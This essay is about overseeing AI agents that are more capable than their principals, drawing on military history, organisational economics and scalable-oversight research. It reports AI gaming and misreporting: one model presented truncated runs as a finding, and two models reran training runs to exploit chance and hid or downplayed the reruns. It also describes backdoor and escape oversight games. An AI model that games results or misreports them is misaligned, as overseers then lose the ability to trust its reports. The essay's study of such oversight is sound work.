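In August 1914 the Kaiser gave an army to his eldest son, Crown Prince Wilhelm, whose largest command had been a regiment, and told him to do whatever his chief of staff, Konstantin Schmidt von Knobelsdorf, advised. Their army attacked Verdun in February 1916. By the spring the prince thought the offensive had failed and wanted to stop it. Knobelsdorf wanted to go on and had the support of Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the General Staff, so the attacks continued for months. The Kaiser didn't move Knobelsdorf to another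 command until August. The prince probably judged the offensive better than Knobelsdorf did, despite being less skilled, but his father had told him not to rely on his own judgement.

### Leaders who kept asking

*Supreme Command* (2002), by the American scholar of strategy Eliot Cohen, studies Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion, none of whom had made a career as a general. According to the Hoover Institution, they prodded their commanders, often to the point of exasperation. The Claremont Review of Books notes that they learned enough detail to ask uncomfortable questions but did not dictate the answers, and that they kept and even promoted officers who disagreed with them. Cohen calls this an "unequal dialogue" because both sides spoke bluntly but nobody doubted that the leader had the last word.

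A layman can question an expert's plan without having a better one. He can put the same question to two generals separately, or ask what the plan assumes about the enemy and what the general expects to see in a month if it is working. He can notice that the answers conflict, or that a general's answer has changed within a few days, even if he can't tell which answer is right.

In The National Interest's *Fighting Men*, the historian Geoffrey Parker objects that Cohen considers only Western democratic leaders since 1861. A bigger problem for anyone hoping to copy the method is that all four leaders were on the winning side. Hitler also had a formidable memory for military detail, constantly questioned his generals and overruled them, with terrible results for his own army. But Churchill let his commanders win some arguments. Questioning seems to help mainly when the questioner is willing to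 hear that he is wrong.

The method suits AI agents in some ways. An agent doesn't get exasperated, and a user can ask the same question of a copy that hasn't seen the earlier conversation, much as Lincoln could ask a second general. But the copies share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two generals.

### How Ludendorff came to govern Germany

The Kaiser's government shows what happens when the questioning stops. In late August 1916 he made Paul von Hindenburg chief of the General Staff, with Erich Ludendorff, the real planner of the two, as his deputy. On paper, the Kaiser was still supreme commander and still appointed and dismissed the chancellor.

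That winter Henning von Holtzendorff, the navy's chief of staff, promised that submarines free to attack any ship would sink 600,000 tons a month and force Britain to make peace within five months. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor, feared that such attacks would bring the United States into the war. But once Hindenburg and Ludendorff backed the plan, he said he could not contradict the military's judgement. In the spring of 1917 the submarines sank roughly the tonnage Holtzendorff had promised, but Britain organised convoys and fought on. The United States declared war in April.

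In July Hindenburg and Ludendorff threatened to resign unless Bethmann Hollweg went, and he did. They used similar pressure against other officials over the following year. Ludendorff was a gifted planner, his staff supplied most of what Berlin knew about the war, and Hindenburg's fame made the threat of resignation frightening. When Ludendorff told the government at the end of September 1918 that it needed an armistice immediately, politicians who had been expecting victory were stunned. The Kaiser dismissed him in a single meeting in October. He could legally have done so at any time in the previous two years, but had believed that Germany couldn't manage without the pair.

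An AI agent could become indispensable without making a threat. Suppose the payroll company's agent has rewritten the payment system bit by bit for two years, and nobody else knows how it works. The head of operations can revoke the agent's access in a minute, but thousands of people might then go unpaid. She can prevent this by maintaining an alternative, for example by having a clerk and a different agent run the payroll from written procedures every sixth month. Each of these runs costs money, and the expense will seem wasteful until she needs the alternative.

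### Why the less informed side approves

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) explains how a subordinate can take over decisions without any threat. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is actual control over the decision. In the model, a principal and a subordinate look for a project to carry out. The principal finds out what each project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. The principal's favourite project is worth *B* to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* is between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree.

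When the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite. When only the subordinate is informed, she approves its proposal, because *αB* is better than nothing and choosing blindly could be ruinous. Before subtracting the cost of finding out, she can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

Suppose *B* is 100, *α* is 0.6, *e* is 0.9 and *E* is 0.2. She decides for herself 20% of the time and approves the subordinate's favourite 72% of the time. In the other 8%, neither knows anything and nothing happens. Her average result is 63.2. If she gave the subordinate the right to decide, and only made suggestions when it was uninformed, she would get 56, so her formal authority is worth 7.2. If she takes on more work and *E* falls to 0.05, she still has to approve every decision, but her formal authority is worth only 1.8.

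Too much work and too little time both lower *E*. Someone who supervises 16 agents and approves their plans between meetings has formal authority over all of them but very little real authority.

Aghion and Tirole's main reason for delegating formal authority applies less to AI agents. A person who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects, so a principal may gain by promising not to interfere. An AI agent probably doesn't search less thoroughly because someone might reject its plan. A firm therefore loses less by keeping the final decision on an AI agent's plans than an army does by keeping the final decision on a major's.

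In the model, a subordinate can also hand over background information that makes the principal's own investigation easier. Doing so helps the subordinate only if the share of its benefit that it would keep under the principal's favourite project is larger than *e*, its own chance of being informed. A very able subordinate has an *e* close to 1, so it does better when she stays uninformed, unless its interests match hers almost perfectly. An AI agent may have no interests in this sense, but training that rewards approved plans could have a similar effect.

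Aghion and Tirole also show how an ignorant principal can regain some control. In the basic model, she prefers any sensible project to none. But if one of the projects would do her serious harm, she can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate shows her evidence that rules out the harmful one. The head of operations could demand a year of activity records, covering twelve month-ends, for every server the agent wants to remove. This works only if she or a colleague can check that the records are genuine, and if she can safely do nothing in the meantime.

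She could also let the agent begin without approval but keep the right to stop it. In the model, reversing a project under way means a loss of *c*, so she steps in only when more than *c* is at stake. Lowering *c* gives her real authority over more decisions. Railway did this for its customers when it extended the 48-hour undo period to programs.

### An estate agent's own house

It is hard to measure whether better-informed subordinates exploit their principals, because we usually don't know what the subordinates would have done for themselves. Estate agents are an exception, since they sell their own homes as well as their clients'. A client can refuse any offer but mostly relies on the agent to say whether a better one is likely.

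Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, found that real estate agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more than comparable homes and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. On a $300,000 house, that is an extra $11,100. If the commission is 6% and the client's agent personally keeps a quarter of it, waiting for the better offer earns the agent about $167 and the client about $10,400. With so little to gain from waiting, even an honest agent could find the first decent offer attractive.

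But agents may simply own nicer houses. *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?* (Liu, Nowak and Smith, 2018) found the usual premium of 3–4% in Phoenix and Atlanta. In that paper and a later version, *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* (Liu, Nowak and colleagues, 2020), the premium faded away once the analysis included the wording of the listings, which mentions features that ordinary sales data leave out. This weakens the evidence that agents talk their clients into selling too cheaply, though it doesn't show that they never do.

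Economists thus disagree about whether this preference gap exists, even though they have plenty of sales to study and can compare how agents sell their own houses with how they sell clients' houses. An AI agent has no house of its own, so the same comparison can't be made. A firm that wants to measure the gap has to plant situations where the firm already knows the right answer, and these get harder to write as the agent becomes more capable than the people writing them.

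### When a machine can check the work

A principal doesn't need to match an agent's skill if a machine can check the result. The clearest case is mathematics, where AI systems proved several famous conjectures in 2026. Many of the proofs have versions in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. It applies the same check even if the proof is too long for anyone to read, and whether a person, one model or many models wrote it.

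Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists chosen by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version of an AI-made proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of the strong nuclear force. OpenAI has not released the 1,147-page written proof, but nobody has to read it to know that the theorem in the Lean file is true.

Someone still has to read the theorem, because the kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement, but not that the statement is what its author wanted to prove. For example, the Yang–Mills problem asks for a mathematically sound quantum theory of a certain kind whose lightest particle has a mass above zero. If a formal statement left out some of the requirements for that kind of theory, a theory of particles that never interact could satisfy it, and physicists have understood such theories for decades. Checking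 the definitions takes expertise, although far less than finding the proof.

The same thing can happen with ordinary software. Suppose the payroll company asks an agent for a payment program and a proof that it never pays anyone twice. A program that pays nobody meets this requirement. The company adds that everyone on the staff list must get the right amount, and the agent proves that too, but the list still includes a man who left in May. Each requirement the company forgets is an unstated limit, like the ones missing from a short order. A company that can't read the formal requirements itself should choose its own experts to read them rather than let the supplier choose.

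Mechanical checking makes an agent's superior skill safe to use, because every proof must pass the same test, no matter how brilliant it is. It also defeats persuasion, because the checker rejects a false step however eloquently the agent argues for it. It helps commanders much less. The battalion commander can verify that no armour used the eastern road, but only after the brigade has crossed or failed to cross. No program can determine beforehand whether the plan is sound.

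### When checking takes an expert

Most office work falls somewhere between a proof and a battle. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, tried to automate its own jobs by giving six models 11 tasks based on its work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other's work.

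*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that needed judgement. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

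For this kind of work, the person giving the order is often still more capable than the agent, but it takes an expert to notice the agent's mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A manager who had never run such an experiment would have seen what looked like a clear, precise result.

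*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, also at Epoch. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. After adjustment for speed, the better of the two achieved 15% of the paper's improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look better, and their working notes showed they knew what this would do. Sol's write-up left out the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. The researchers had to check every result themselves.

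An agent that reports only the best of several runs can mislead its principal. If repeated runs of one method vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average exceed the method's true score by about 1.5 points. Even a reader who knows statistics well can't tell that from a real improvement unless she knows about the other nine runs. The agent's advantage here is information, so the principal can address the problem without matching the agent's skill. She can ask for a complete log of runs and have somebody repeat the winning one once, with settings fixed beforehand.

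### Debates before a weaker judge

Logs and repetitions don't help with a question such as whether a contract allows the company to store records abroad. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. One might argue that the contract permits storage abroad, and the other might point to an exception in clause 14. The judge then only has to read clause 14, not the other 80 pages. They hoped that false claims would be harder to defend than to expose, so that a judge could settle questions she couldn't answer alone.

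Debate between AI models has worked well when the judge lacks information more than ability. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two models that had read a story debated questions about it before judges who hadn't. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Weaker models acting as judges reached 76%, compared with 48%.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested more kinds of question, with models as judges. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single strong model argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Debate worked better than consultancy on every kind of task. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, it helped reliably only when the debaters had read something the judge hadn't. When everyone had the same information and the debaters were merely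 more capable, the results were mixed. On this evidence, it is easier to oversee a subordinate who has information his superior lacks, like the company commander at Corve, than a strategist who draws better conclusions than his commander from the same reports.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes with the size of the gap. They had models of different strengths play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or catch an opponent, and rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the opponent's rating in a game is *d* points higher than the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

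1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

They then related skill at each game to a general rating, taken from a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. These are the overseer's estimated chances against an opponent whose general rating is 400 points higher:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing two stronger models argue | 51.7% |
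| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest chance of success only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. At this capability gap, debate barely improves on guessing, and the other methods' chances of success fall further as the gap widens.

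Greater ability favors oversight more in some games than in others. In the debates shown in the main results, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no more successful at misleading them. In the code game, opponents gained more from general ability than overseers did, mainly because more capable models more often wrote a backdoor that worked, though their working backdoors were no harder to spot.

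The percentages in the table already include a way of narrowing the gap. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and so on up the chain. Every link has to hold. An invented case shows how much this can help. Suppose overseeing is the easier side of a game, so that an overseer has a 400-point head start over an opponent of equal general ability, and both sides improve at the same rate:

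| Gap in general rating | One overseer | Best chain | Links in the best chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 91% | 1 |
| 400 | 50% | 58% | 2 |
| 800 | 9% | 33% | 4 |
| 1,600 | 0.1% | 11% | 8 |

With the head start, a chain of overseers improves the odds on a task that was very unlikely to succeed, but the odds are still poor. Without it, a chain lowers them. At a gap of 400, a single overseer succeeds 9% of the time and a chain of two only 6%. The calculation also assumes that the links fail independently, but models that share a flaw may pass it all the way up the chain.

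Engels and colleagues used models that newer ones have overtaken, and they told the opponents to misbehave, so the rates they measured don't predict how often people will lose control of a real agent. The overseers in these games also had no locks, undo periods or second experts. The numbers matter less than the pattern, in which a weaker judge can cope with a modest gap in capability but does progressively worse as the gap grows.

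People's own biases can also make it hard to check a more capable agent. In *Confirmation bias*, a 2025 study, people judged answers from a model they knew was usually but not always right. The study found no overall advantage from the simple protocols it tested, although seeing arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong. After looking things up online, participants became more confident in the model's answers, even incorrect ones. Cohen's statesmen could question their generals for years, but someone who starts by expecting the expert to be right may research a question honestly and still not change her mind.

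### When the agent understands the intent better than its author

So far, the principal has known what she wanted but struggled to judge whether she was getting it. Delegation is harder still when the agent foresees consequences of the intent that the principal does not. Suppose the payroll company puts an agent in charge of its systems for a year, with orders to pay every client's staff on time at the lowest cost. In June the agent recommends leaving the cloud provider by September. Its argument draws on forty contracts, ten years of price changes and a forecast of what competitors will do. The head of operations, who wrote the intent, can't follow the argument.

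She could defer to the agent, have it explain and wait for her decision, or narrow the task. Some invented numbers help to compare these. Suppose such recommendations are right nine times in ten, and following a right one gains the firm 100. She is a mediocre judge, who approves 80% of the right recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones. A small trial, if one is possible, would reveal whether the agent is right before the firm commits itself. The average results, before the cost of any delay or trial, depend on how much harm a wrong move does:

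| Harm if the agent is wrong | Defer | Explain and wait | Stay with the provider | Small trial first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 66 | 0 | 90 |
| 1,000 | −10 | 12 | 0 | 90 |
| 3,000 | −210 | −108 | 0 | 90 |

When the harm is small, her review makes things worse because she rejects more good advice than bad, which counts against insisting on approving everything. In the middle row, her review is worth having even though she misses most of the errors. In the bottom row, neither the agent's judgement nor hers is good enough, and she should turn the recommendation down unless she can test it.

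The case for deferring also depends on which decisions the nine in ten comes from. A good record at choosing server sizes is weak evidence of good judgment about leaving a provider, which the firm may do once in a decade. A patient has better grounds for deferring to a surgeon, because the surgeon has done the operation before and the patient can ask another surgeon. The agent is also better than the head of operations at predicting what will happen, but not necessarily at judging what matters to her. She might willingly pay more to keep a provider whose engineers once worked all weekend to rescue her payroll. If the agent tells her that she would want to leave if she understood the matter, it is making a claim about what she values as well as about prices, and she is the better authority on what she values.

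Having the agent explain its recommendation and wait for approval protects her only if the explanation lets her tell good advice from bad. If the agent is persuasive enough to get every recommendation approved, she is still deferring to it, and her review only adds a delay. She can instead ask for the one assumption that would reverse the recommendation if it were false, the evidence that rules out a missed payday, and the strongest argument for staying, written by a different model. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats the choice as a game in which the person is an active player, and proves that people can safely keep oversight to a minimum under certain structural conditions. Roughly, these conditions require that what benefits the agent does not harm the person, and she can't be sure of that here.

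Waiting also carries risks. If prices rise in September, a careful review that ends in October is too late to change the outcome. In an office, that delay usually costs money, but a commander whose staff system detects an encirclement forming may lose a division while waiting for its explanation.

The trial does best in every row, and she should pay for it if it costs less than the improvement, which is 10 in the top row, 78 in the middle and 90 at the bottom. She could tell the agent to copy the backups to the new provider, run one small client's payroll there for two months and negotiate a price without signing. Each step is reversible and produces evidence she can read. But she gives up some of the agent's advantage, because the agent may have seen a reason to move everything at once.

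However, a trial has to test the doubtful part of the argument. Anyone who had judged Holtzendorff's plan by the tonnage sunk in the spring of 1917 would have expected Britain to make peace by the summer. The navy understood the tonnage, but the weak step in the plan was the assumption that losing ships would make Britain surrender. For the payroll company, two smooth months with one client would show that the new provider's computers work, which nobody doubted, but would not test the forecast that the old provider is about to raise its prices. She could test that forecast by having the agent write down, before July, what the old provider will do in July and August.

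Some decisions can't be tested on a small scale first. A general can't land a tenth of an army on a hostile beach to see how it goes. If a mistake in such a decision would be ruinous, the bottom row of the table applies, and people should reject a departure from the order if they can't verify it, even when the agent is usually right. This means they will sometimes lose a battle that the agent could have won.
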